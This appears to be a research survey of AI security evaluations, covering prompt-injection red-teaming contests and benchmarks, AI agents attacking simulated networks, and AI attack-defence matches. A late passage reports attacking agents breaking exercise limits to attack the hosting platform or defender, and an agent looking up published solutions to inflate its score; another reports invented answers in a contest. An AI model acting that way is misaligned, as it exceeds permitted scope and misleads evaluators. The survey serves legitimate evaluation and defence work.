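Only 44 of the replayed attacks had beaten Opus 4.5, so the top row of the table is based on a small sample. Contestants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on others, which would make attacks look more transferable than if people had written them separately.

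A contest with only one scenario can make a model look safer than it is. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts to get a secret out of an assistant built on Opus 4.6 all failed. He takes this as a sign that training has made such attacks much harder, but he still advises against using an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage. The Arena results support his caution, because the earlier Opus 4.5 withstood every attack in 24 scenarios but failed in 13 others.

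### Turning a contest into a benchmark

Gray Swan saved some of the winning attacks as benchmarks so that new models could be tested without another contest. After the first contest, Zou and colleagues used a stricter judge to remove doubtful successes and kept up to five attacks for each combination of model and scenario, which left 4,700. They estimated that the computing for their replay experiments cost roughly $1,000, a tiny fraction of the prize money. The 2,679 attacks from the second contest were selected in a similar way, with up to nine per combination.

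The first benchmark has a private leaderboard, so developers can get a score without seeing the full set of attacks. This keeps them from training a model to recognise those particular attacks, and it keeps criminals from getting attacks that work. After the second contest, the organisers released the scenarios and judging software but only 95 of the attacks, all of which worked on an open Qwen model but not on any of the closed models.

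The attacks were only partly secret, however. To help it train defences, each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight models, which anyone can download. Going by the published breakdown, nearly half of the 2,679 attacks had worked against a Claude model or an open-weight one, so Anthropic would have been entitled to see them. A later Claude model's good score on this set could partly reflect training on the same attacks. The UK institute and CAISI received all the attacks, so they can run the full test independently.

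Replaying saved attacks also changed how the models ranked. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the easiest model to break in the live contest, but Qwen3 VL and Nova 1 Premier did worse than Gemini in the replay. During the contest, people could look for each model's particular weaknesses, but most of the saved attacks used on a model had first beaten a different one. The replayed attacks beat Opus 4.5 only 2.5% of the time, but fewer than 2% of the attacks in the set came from people who had beaten it.

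Replaying the attacks also showed that some successes were partly luck. The contest had scored each attack only once, and many failed when the researchers tried them again on the model they had originally beaten. At least half still worked against the Claude and GPT models.

The first benchmark became too easy within about a year. When Zou's team released it in July 2025, nearly every model failed nearly every scenario within 100 tries. That November, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers with 100 tries succeeded 63% of the time against Opus 4.5 and up to 92% against its rivals. The Japanese news site TechFeed reports that by mid-2026, Claude models resisted almost all the attacks, and Anthropic switched to a new benchmark with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Anthropic had developed it with Gray Swan, the UK institute and CAISI.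 OpenAI (2026) likewise wrote in *GPT-Red* that the usual robustness tests had become too easy for its latest models.

Scores on the new benchmark are already low for some models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's results from July. With 15 tries, an attacker had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. These differences are large, and the benchmark still distinguishes the companies' models. As with any fixed set of attacks, new ones might succeed more often. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports results from adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, as well as from the benchmark.

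Gray Swan has responded by continuing to hold contests. In March 2026, it planned to update the benchmark every quarter with new scenarios and models. Its largest contest so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, began in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes and new scenarios each week until 2 November. The company does not appear to have published the results yet.

Finding enough capable attackers is becoming harder. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the best performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking chatbots. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The company has added training and beginners' challenges to attract more attackers. If the attackers become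 less skilled overall, attack success rates will fall from one contest to the next even if the models are no safer.

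## What do simulated networks show that separate hacking tasks do not?

In the public contests, people attacked AI systems. Evaluators can also test an AI system as the attacker, by giving it separate hacking tasks or placing it in a simulated network called a cyber range. The tasks show which techniques the system has mastered, and a range also shows whether it can combine them into a complete attack. Some models that do well on the tasks make much less progress in a range.

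### How a range works

Security experts build a range by setting up a network of simulated machines, called hosts, and usually planting weaknesses that create at least one route from the attacker's starting point to the goal. Each stage of the route tends to supply something needed for the next. For example, a password found on one host may open a second, which may connect to a part of the network the attacker couldn't reach before. The Last Ones, the 32-step range described earlier, belongs to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It has about 20 hosts in four parts, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

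The attacker starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether it could break in from outside. It then works without human help until it reaches the goal or uses up its budget. AISI sets the budget in tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes, and stops a run on The Last Ones after 100 million. It usually gives each model ten runs and reports how many runs reached the end and how many steps the model completed on average.

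AISI also has 96 separate "narrow cyber tasks", each testing a particular skill, such as attacking a website or working out how a program works from its compiled code. The easiest suit people with some technical background, and the hardest usually require more than ten years' experience. To compare new models with old ones, AISI uses 70 of these tasks and allows five attempts at each, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, a fortieth of the tokens allowed for a run on the range.

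A long attack is harder than its separate steps because failures accumulate. Suppose an agent succeeds at any given step 95% of the time. If a single failure ended the attack, the agent would complete all 32 steps only 19% of the time, even though it would score about 95% on the steps tested separately. If it noticed each failure and could retry once with the same odds, it would finish about 92% of the time. An agent that recovers well can therefore get much further than an equally skilled one that doesn't.

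The agent also has to plan. It must choose which hosts to examine, remember what it has found over millions of tokens, and abandon dead ends before the budget runs out. Separate tasks require less of this because their designers have already chosen the target.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, has seven steps and simulates an attack on an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports results on both ranges for seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the oldest model, GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and the newest, Opus 4.6, completed 9.8.

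Models also got further when AISI let them use more computing. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special expertise from the person running the model. Each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps. For Opus 4.6, that increase added about six steps, bringing its average to 16. AISI saw no plateau, so a test with a small budget can badly underestimate what a determined attacker could do with the same model. Weak models may benefit less. In a later AISI chart reproduced by The Decoder, GPT-4o's progress levels off early, while the newest models keep advancing well past 1 million tokens.

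The number of steps completed is only a rough measure of progress, because some steps take much longer than others. The best single run in this study completed 22 of the 32 steps, more than two-thirds. But the researchers estimated that a human expert would need about six hours for those steps and 14 for the whole range, so by that estimate the run covered less than half of the work. AISI later estimated 20 hours for the whole range, which suggests that the human figures are approximate too.

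On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It finished in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It was still making progress when it reached the token limit. AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them.

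Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck on the range's ordinary computer systems, so AISI learned little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Any range built as a chain has this weakness, because a model that fails at an early step is never tested on the later ones. Separate tasks avoid this by testing each skill independently.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* says it succeeded in two of ten runs, but the later *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* says three. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few runs, chance could explain the difference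 between three successes and six. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress, since every earlier model had failed to complete that range.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range called Zero Energy, and published the first results on 1 December 2026. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate Windows domains for corporate systems, management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the machines run security software.

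Zero Energy's biggest change from The Last Ones is that AISI did not plant a route to the goal. When designers plant a route, they know that a solution exists and which techniques it requires, so the test mostly measures whether a model can find what they hid. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says Zero Energy aims to test whether a model can discover and exploit a route in a network that experts have tried to secure.

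AISI tested three OpenAI models. Each began on a machine with standard hacking tools, but had no internet access or login details for the company's accounts. AISI told each model only the goal, which was to take control of the research domain by recovering an encoded form of its administrator's password.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
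| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens, less than the limit AISI had set for The Last Ones, so a bigger budget does not explain its success.

Press coverage often led with the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (e.g. Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The median run took almost three times as long. Some articles also contrasted those five hours with the five months AISI had needed to build the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects that this comparison doesn't show how quickly human attackers would have succeeded.

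The two Astra models got in by forming hypotheses about the hardened services, designing experiments to test them, combining what they learned from different systems, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. That may be partly because a range with a planted route gives a model less reason to do original research.

AISI said that its results support OpenAI's classification of both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in OpenAI's safety framework. One criterion for that level is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target, from beginning to end, when given only a high-level goal. High scores on separate tasks would have been weaker evidence, because a model can solve all of them without planning a whole attack.

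### The conditions of the test

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results show what the models are capable of. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on, as they are in public use. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on risky cybersecurity help and extra vetting for people who want broader access.

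The network's security software ran automatically, but no person or AI agent investigated alerts or responded to the intrusion. The test therefore cannot show whether the models would have escaped detection or kept their access in a company with a working security team.

An error in the router's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The models were supposed to take over the machines exposed to the outside first, but the error let them make their connections look as if they came from inside the network. They could then skip that stage and reach protected internal services directly. Thesis9 reports that AISI compares this to "assumed compromise", a test in which the attacker already has a foothold.

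Because of the error, Zero Energy does not show that the models can break into a hardened network from outside. The Last Ones does not show this either, since it also begins after the attacker has gained access. The error does not undermine the result much, because the models still had no login details and had to get from the internal services to control of the research domain. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, so the error alone did not make the task easy. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately.

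Other details made the network easier to attack than some real ones. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it did not work well on the virtual machines. The software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI has not estimated how much difference either made.

The network was also small and had no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems. Zorz quotes AISI as saying that a network without cloud services is unusual today. The simplicity could have helped the models by giving them less to search through, or hindered them, because a large company with thousands of employees and forgotten machines would probably have offered more ways in.

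AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Better supporting software, a larger budget or a skilled person directing the model might improve them. Likewise, GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

### Comparing ranges and separate tasks

AISI has used both simulated networks and separate hacking tasks to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so the lag is roughly how long defenders have to prepare before criminals can use equally capable models without restrictions.

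On the narrow tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated network The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The contrast was sharper for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which matched Opus 4.5, five months older, on the narrow tasks but did worse on The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading models even when new.

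GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled. So it was not slower or less skilled throughout. It may have lacked a technique that the next step required or lost track of a long attack. AISI says the record of completed steps does not show which.

This is one reason AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks. The other is that it has only a few ranges. A model that lacks a single technique might fail one or two of 70 separate tasks, but if it needs that technique at step 12 of a range, it could lose credit for the remaining 20 steps as well. AISI found broadly similar results on its other ranges, so the longer lag is probably not specific to The Last Ones. It also warns that it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, which may have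 lowered their results slightly.

The comparison also depends on the choice of budget. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but a full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The extra attempts would help only if some got much further than average, but a comparison at equal cost would probably show a smaller lag.

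Closed models also perform differently on the two kinds of test. Mythos Preview solved AISI's expert-level tasks 73% of the time but finished The Last Ones in only 30% of runs. Someone who saw only one of these figures might have overestimated how often it would finish The Last Ones or underestimated its technical skill.

Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 20 of 22 separate challenges at least once. Its average success rate was 59% on CyScenarioBench, a set of longer scenarios that require planning and recovery from failures. These figures exaggerate the gap in performance, because a separate challenge counts as solved even if the model succeeded only once, while every failed attempt at a scenario lowers the average.

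Irregular also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which averaged 27% on CyScenarioBench. GPT-6 Astra scored roughly twice that. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. The tests are different, but the larger gap on Zero Energy probably comes partly from the scoring. When a long attack counts only if it reaches the end, a moderate improvement at each step can take a model from never succeeding to always succeeding. Reporting the steps completed, as AISI does for The Last Ones, shows such improvements earlier.

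### Why ranges become too easy

A test is saturated when the best systems score too high for it to distinguish between them. Within a few months, models went from completing no runs of The Last Ones to completing six in ten. AISI had expected Zero Energy to last longer, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised the institute.

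GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both have a 100% success rate on Zero Energy, so success rate no longer shows which is the better attacker. It is also imprecise with only 12 runs, since a model that really succeeded 80% of the time would still win all 12 about 7% of the time. Time and cost still distinguish the two models, because GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of the hours and less than half the money. But these measures don't show whether a future model could defeat a better-protected network.

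Replacing a saturated range with a harder one also means that new results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot quantify the difference. The move from 3 successes in 10 on one range to 12 in 12 on the other therefore shows that progress was rapid, but not how large it was.

Using real targets of graded difficulty can delay saturation. Irregular's FrontierCyber tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but it succeeded on 39% of the FrontierCyber challenges that Irregular rates as hard and on none in the top difficulty category.

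Another way is to add a defender. AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models, and said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Zero Energy has stronger defences than The Last Ones, but it is still partly static, because only its automatic security software can react to an attack. A model can spend 15 hours trying ideas on a network where people never intervene, but if a security team were watching, any failed attempt could reveal the attack.

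## How much less do attacks succeed when a defender responds?

In the largest study to compare attacks with and without a defender, three leading AI agents all broke into the same 30 services when nobody was defending them. After rival agents had time to repair those services, the three succeeded 35% to 52% of the time. A smaller study added AI defenders to networks that an AI attacker had already taken over, and the attacker then got nothing on some of them. The defenders' reactions explain only part of these drops, and some defenders kept the attacker out by making their own servers unreachable.

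### How a CyberArena match works

The larger study is CyberArena, an attack-defence CTF for AI agents. Researchers at 2077AI, three University of California campuses and other institutions released it in October 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026) that 12 agents played 466 valid matches. Each agent was a model running in software that lets it use tools; one, for example, was GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex.

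Two agents play each match, each with its own copy of the same flawed service. A match has three 20-minute rounds, and both agents act in real time. At the start of each round, the system plants new flags and cancels the ones captured in the round before, but patches stay in place. An attacker therefore can't keep scoring with the same script once the defender has patched the flaw that the script exploits.

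The score has three equal parts: the rounds in which an agent captured a flag, the rounds in which it kept its own, and how well its service kept working. Agents may rewrite the service's code or restart it, but they lose points if they switch it off or block all traffic, because separate programs keep checking it. Each of the 40 tasks has its own test of whether the service still works. An airline booking service, for example, would presumably have to keep taking bookings.

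Fourteen of the tasks come from earlier contests, including DEF CON finals, and 26 come from publicly known flaws in open-source software. For each task, the team built a flawed version and a repaired one, then confirmed that a sample attack worked only on the flawed version and that both passed the health checks. So every task has at least one repair that stops the sample attack without breaking the service. Models may remember some of the public flaws, and their fixes, from training, which could help either attackers or defenders.

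### The same 30 tasks, with and without an opponent

The researchers also ran the 40 tasks as ordinary CTF challenges, with no defender and two tries at each. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 all solved the same 30. In matches that used those 30 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's capture rate had fallen to 52% by the third round, Opus 4.8's to 37% and GLM-5.3's to 35%.

The three agents tied on the fixed version of these tasks, but in the matches GPT-5.6 Sol finished 15 points ahead of its nearest rival. It also came first overall with 78.6 points, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 73.8 and GLM-5.3 with 68.5. These points come from a statistical rating model and are relative to the other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol won 83% of its matches and Opus 5 won 86%, while no other agent won more than 59%. GLM-5.3 finished 3.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8 despite capturing slightly fewer flags on the 30 tasks, so it must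 have gained points elsewhere, perhaps in defence.

In the first round, GPT-5.6 Sol took a median of 2.3 minutes to deploy its first patch, while the other agents' medians ranged from 3.9 to 12.3 minutes. After losing a flag in one round, it lost another in the next round 44% of the time, compared with an average of 62% for the other agents. 机器之心 reports that the researchers saw fast, flexible defence as the main thing setting the top models apart. But GPT-5.6 Sol may also write better patches, so its speed may not explain its lower rate of repeat losses.

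One match between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 shows how the timing worked:

- At 0.7 minutes, GPT-5.6 Sol captured its opponent's flag.
- At 1.2 minutes, it had already patched its own service. It then attacked the patched service to check that the repair worked, and fixed a similar flaw.
- Opus 4.8 found the original flaw independently, as well as two variants. It combined all three repairs into one update, which it deployed at 18.9 minutes, just before the round ended.

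By then, Opus 4.8 had long since lost its flag. A test that counted only the flaws each agent found would probably have rated Opus 4.8 as equal or better, but it captured no flags. Slowness was not its only problem, because GPT-5.6 Sol also scored in the other two rounds, when the update was already in place.

Patches did not always stop the attacker. In one recorded game, a patch prevented the attacker from reusing an earlier attack, but in another the attacker found a way around the patch. In a third, a plug-in that was apparently the attacker's kept working after the defender's repair.

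Across the 12 agents, good attackers were usually good defenders too, with a correlation of 0.85. This suggests that the small model alias2-mini is unusual, since it could defend some networks but captured no flags when attacking them. The link was weaker for particular kinds of flaw. Except in cryptography, an agent especially good at exploiting one kind was not necessarily good at defending against it.

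### Whole networks with and without a defender

CyberArena's agents fight over individual services, while *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, released by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues in April 2026, makes a similar comparison on whole networks. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked each network first without a defender and then with one. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a model that companies can run on their own machines instead of sending data to an outside provider.

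The first set of tests ran in one-hour sessions on two networks from MHBench, an open-source collection. The researchers tried three ways of placing the defender: one agent on a single machine that the attacker might have to pass through, a separate agent on every machine, or one agent on a central machine with full control over all the others.

| Defender | Flags captured on the 6-machine network | Flags captured on the 30-machine network |
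|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent on a single machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30, depending on the machine |
| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One central agent | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Guarding a single machine achieved little because the attacker could go around it. On the small network, the defender secured one web server within five minutes, but the attacker used the same flaw on the other. The central agent was as effective as putting an agent on every machine, and usually much cheaper. With Opus 4.6 defending the large network, the central agent cost $1.31 and the 30 separate agents cost $63.

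The zeros on the large network overstate how well the defenders did. Both models configured every machine to reject incoming connections by default, which the paper acknowledges made every server unreachable. This blocks the attacker, but a company could not do business that way. The MHBench tests counted only flags, so they did not penalize the defenders for the outage. In CyberArena, the defenders would have lost points for availability.

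The researchers then used two networks from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs exercises for military, government and business clients. One had about 20 machines and the other about 15, and both were more complex and realistic than the MHBench networks. On both, the defender had a 30-minute head start, a map of the network, the administrators' passwords and access to the monitoring tools. The attacker had to discover the internal network.

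The first network imitates a technology company. With no defender, the attacker needed just over four hours to take over 11 of the 13 machines it found. With Opus 4.6 defending, the attacker took over six machines and needed more than 12 hours, although it still gained control of the company's user accounts. The defender had changed the account passwords but left the factory password on a monitoring system. The attacker logged in to that system and found the new passwords in the records of the defender's commands.

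When alias2-mini defended the same network, it noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6. It also removed malware that Opus 4.6 had missed. But it never changed the account passwords, and after four hours it locked itself out of its own machine. The attacker took over 11 machines, as many as with no defender and in roughly the same time. The researchers had developed the defender's instructions with Opus 4.6 and did not adapt them for the smaller model, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

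On the second network, which imitates a healthcare provider and a government agency, the attacker took over no machines against either defender. Opus 4.6 detected the attack after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get back in. The other defender, alias2-mini, put firewall rules on its own machine instead of the network's firewalls, and it watched a part of the network that was not under attack. The researchers attribute alias2-mini's success mainly to strong passwords and login limits that were in place before the exercise began.

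### How far to trust the network results

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarise their findings as a fall in attacker success from 41–100% without defenders to 0–55% with them. The two ranges do not cover the same tests. The 41% is an average across eight MHBench networks, only two of which the researchers also tested with defenders. The 55% comes from the first commercial network, where the attacker compromised six machines with a defender present and 11 without one. The lower range also leaves out the tests with single-machine defenders, in which the attacker still captured 60% to 70% of the flags. It leaves out alias2-mini's failure on the first commercial network as well.

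Another weakness is that the researchers ran each defended condition on the commercial networks only once. They had two undefended sessions on the first network and used the one in which the attacker took over 11 machines as the baseline. In the other, some workstations crashed and the attacker took over only six machines, the same number as when Opus 4.6 was defending. Chance could therefore explain much of the drop from 11 machines to six, although the defender's password changes clearly slowed the attacker.

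On the second network, the attacker had about 48 hours across several undefended sessions and took control of 16 machines in the longest. The defended sessions lasted less than seven hours each. In one undefended session of about four hours, the attacker took control of only three machines, so a fairer comparison would be a drop from three machines to none.

Single runs can be unreliable. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a study in which each agent repeated an identical attack scenario 100 times, and success rates ranged from 25% to 85%. If an attacker succeeds 60% of the time on an undefended network, and evaluators add a useless defender and run the attack once, there is a 40% chance that the attack will fail and the defender will appear to have worked.

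The study's backers also have a commercial interest in the result. Alias Robotics develops alias2-mini, and staff from CYBER RANGES, which sells exercises, co-wrote the paper. Alias Robotics had already argued for this format in December 2025, when Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) called CTFs made up of separate tasks "a solved game" for well-built agents in *Cybersecurity AI*. The later paper does, however, describe alias2-mini's failures in detail.

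RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also concludes that evaluations should include defenders who can detect and counter an attack, but warns that such tests are much more complex and expensive. Running the models is only part of the expense. In CyberArena, it cost an average of $30.60 a match for Opus 5, the most expensive agent, and $4.70 for GLM-5.3.

Some attacking agents also went outside the limits of the exercise when defenders blocked them. They attacked the platform hosting the network, or the defender's own machine, until the researchers added explicit limits to the agents' instructions. In an earlier test without defenders, a team of agents appeared to capture 19 of 27 flags, but it had looked up published solutions, and the researchers could verify only 14. Such shortcuts can make an attacker look more skilled than it is unless evaluators read the records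 of what it did.

### When neither side breaks through

Early matches between AI agents often ended in a draw. In another *Cybersecurity AI* paper, Balassone and colleagues (2025) ran 23 attack-defence matches, and 12 had no winner. Most often, both teams kept their services running and neither captured a flag. Only three of the 11 wins came from captured flags. Most of the others presumably went to whichever team kept its services running better, so an agent could win without a successful attack if its opponent had broken its own services.

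In one draw, a team earned 100 points for a flag but lost 100 because its own service was unavailable, a penalty that an ordinary CTF would not have applied.

Balassone and colleagues found no statistically significant difference overall between attack and defence when they counted a defence as successful only if it stopped the attack completely and kept the service available. With only 23 matches, they could easily have missed a real difference. Defence looked easier by looser measures. Agents detected a flaw in their own machine 60.9% of the time and patched one 54.3% of the time, but gained initial access to the opponent's machine only 28.3% of the time. These rates are not directly comparable, because a patch may leave another way in or break the service, while initial access is close to a successful attack.

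Draws were also common in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), which pitted the model alias1 against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each team had one attacking and one defending agent per machine, and the teams competed over ten machines for 20 minutes. A scoreless draw is hard to interpret, but newer models seem to have made such matches more informative. In CyberArena, the two best agents won more than four-fifths of their matches. Its three-part score can also separate two agents when neither captures a flag.

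### What the drop measures

Some of the drop in attack success in CyberArena would probably have occurred without a defender. The three agents started from 100% only because the researchers picked tasks that all three had solved. Suppose an agent breaks into a service on 80% of tries, and the solo test counts a task as solved if either of two tries succeeds. The agent would solve 96% of such tasks in the solo test but capture only 80% of the flags in a match that allowed one serious attempt per round, even if the opponent did nothing.

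Agents also have less time and attention for attacking in a match, because each round lasts 20 minutes and they have their own service to repair. Evaluators could measure this effect by giving an agent the same time limit and repair work but an opponent that never patches. Time pressure alone cannot explain a decline from the first round to the third, because every round is the same length. Accumulated patches are a more likely cause, although each round also brings new flags, which may need a different kind of access.

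Even when patches cause the entire drop in attack success, the attacker may have missed a way in that was still open. If the defender had closed every way in, we can't judge the attacker's ability to adapt from its failure. GPT-5.6 Sol's higher capture rate suggests that the other two agents missed some openings, but the comparison is not quite fair because they sometimes had to attack GPT-5.6 Sol, the fastest defender, and it presumably never had to attack itself.

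*ACEA* (2026) is a system for testing attacks on language models against defences. When the defence blocks an attack, the system still generates and scores the reply that the target would have given, but doesn't deliver it to the attacker. Evaluators can then see whether the defence stopped a dangerous attack or one that would have failed anyway. They could do something similar in a hacking match by running each failed attack on an unpatched copy of the service to see whether it would have worked without the patch.

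*ACEA* also separately counts the attacks that the defence itself stopped, excluding those that failed without its intervention. Few of the attacks stopped on the second commercial network would count for alias2-mini, because the existing passwords and login limits provided most of the protection there.

Much of what *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* measured was preparation. On the small MHBench network, the central defender secured all six machines within three minutes, whereas the attacker had needed 29 minutes to capture its first flag when nobody was defending. An administrator could have made the same changes before the test, and a static range would then have shown a similar drop in attack success. Opus 4.6's defence of the second commercial network is better evidence of a reaction, because the model identified and blocked an attack in progress, although its earlier preparation also helped.

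### What only a live match can score

A fixed task can show whether an agent finds a flaw or writes a working patch, and it can include a time limit and a check that the patched service still runs. But it cannot show whether an agent attacks or repairs first when both are urgent, whether it recovers after a break-in, or whether it finds another route when an opponent closes the one it was using. It also would not have exposed Opus 4.6's mistake with the monitoring system. The new passwords were sound, and the weakness mattered only because an intruder was there to read the defender's commands.

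A live exercise also has to account for the damage a defender does to its own side. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a study of AI defenders on live ranges, proposes a resilience score between 0 and 1 that depends on when and how far the defender contained the attack and on the state of the network at the end. A penalty for collateral damage can remove up to 20% of the score. Availability makes up a third of the score in CyberArena but was not scored in the MHBench tests. An agent that disconnects every machine could therefore get full marks in the MHBench tests and lose a third of the points in CyberArena.

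The right weighting depends on the organisation. In *BlueSTAR*, availability matters most when the agent is defending a power grid, and confidentiality matters most when the attacker is trying to steal files. Disconnecting a file server for an hour may be a sensible way to stop a theft, but disconnecting a power grid could itself cause a blackout.

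## How do AI systems compare with people in live attack and defence?

In student defence contests, teams of AI agents have finished near the middle of the rankings. An AI attacker did better on a real university network, where it outscored nine of ten professionals at finding flaws, although nobody was trying to keep it out. Both kinds of test revealed mistakes that fixed tasks had not shown.

### Claude in the student defence contests

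In April 2026, Anthropic entered a team of Claude agents in the national final of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which students run a company's network while professionals attack it. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, reports that up to 32 Claude agents, working with little help from Anthropic's staff, competed against ten teams of eight students. Claude came seventh of the 11 teams, ahead of four student teams that had qualified through regional contests.

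The attackers used AI too. Two of them, David Cowen and Evan Anderson, attacked the Claude team with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and relied on it so heavily that they sometimes went out for food while it kept probing. During one lunch run, an agent detected a blue team's newly installed software, looked up the default password and broke in. Cowen said the agents were only as good as the people using them. He and Anderson gave them narrow tasks and watched for serious mistakes.

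A month earlier, Claude had come fifth of nine in the western regional. *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* gives the most detailed account. It is by qweary (2026), a red team member who had built an AI attack tool for the season and so has an interest in showing how well it worked. The Claude team, which had 30 to 40 agents, did worse than most student teams at keeping services running and avoiding penalties for break-ins. But by qweary's estimate, it answered more of the business tasks that arrive during the event than all the other teams combined. A scoring program that only counted replies would have put Claude far ahead, but the volunteers who marked the answers judged over half of Claude's to be nonsensical, invented or incomplete.

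Anthropic had also entered Claude in seven contests in 2025, two of them live defence contests and five with fixed tasks. The table combines Anthropic's results with those from 2026.

| Date | Contest | Format | Claude's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Western regional qualifier | Live defence | 10th of 28 |
| March 2025 | PicoCTF | Fixed tasks | 297th of 10,460, with 32 of 41 tasks solved |
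| March 2025 | AI vs Human | Fixed tasks | 30th of 161, with 19 of 20 solved |
| March 2025 | Western regional | Live defence | 6th of 9 |
| April 2025 | PlaidCTF | Fixed tasks | None solved |
| April 2025 | DEF CON qualifier | Fixed tasks | None solved |
| June 2025 | Airbnb's contest | Fixed tasks | 39th of about 180, with 15 of 30 solved |
| March 2026 | Western regional | Live defence | 5th of 9 |
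| April 2026 | National final | Live defence | 7th of 11 |

Claude's fixed-task results depended mostly on how hard the tasks were. PicoCTF is for school pupils and beginners, whereas PlaidCTF is hard enough that about 70% of teams, like Claude, solved nothing. In Airbnb's contest, Claude solved 13 tasks in the first hour, which put it in fourth place, but only two more over the next two days. A defender can't skip hard tasks as a contestant can, because attackers can go after whichever machine it neglects.

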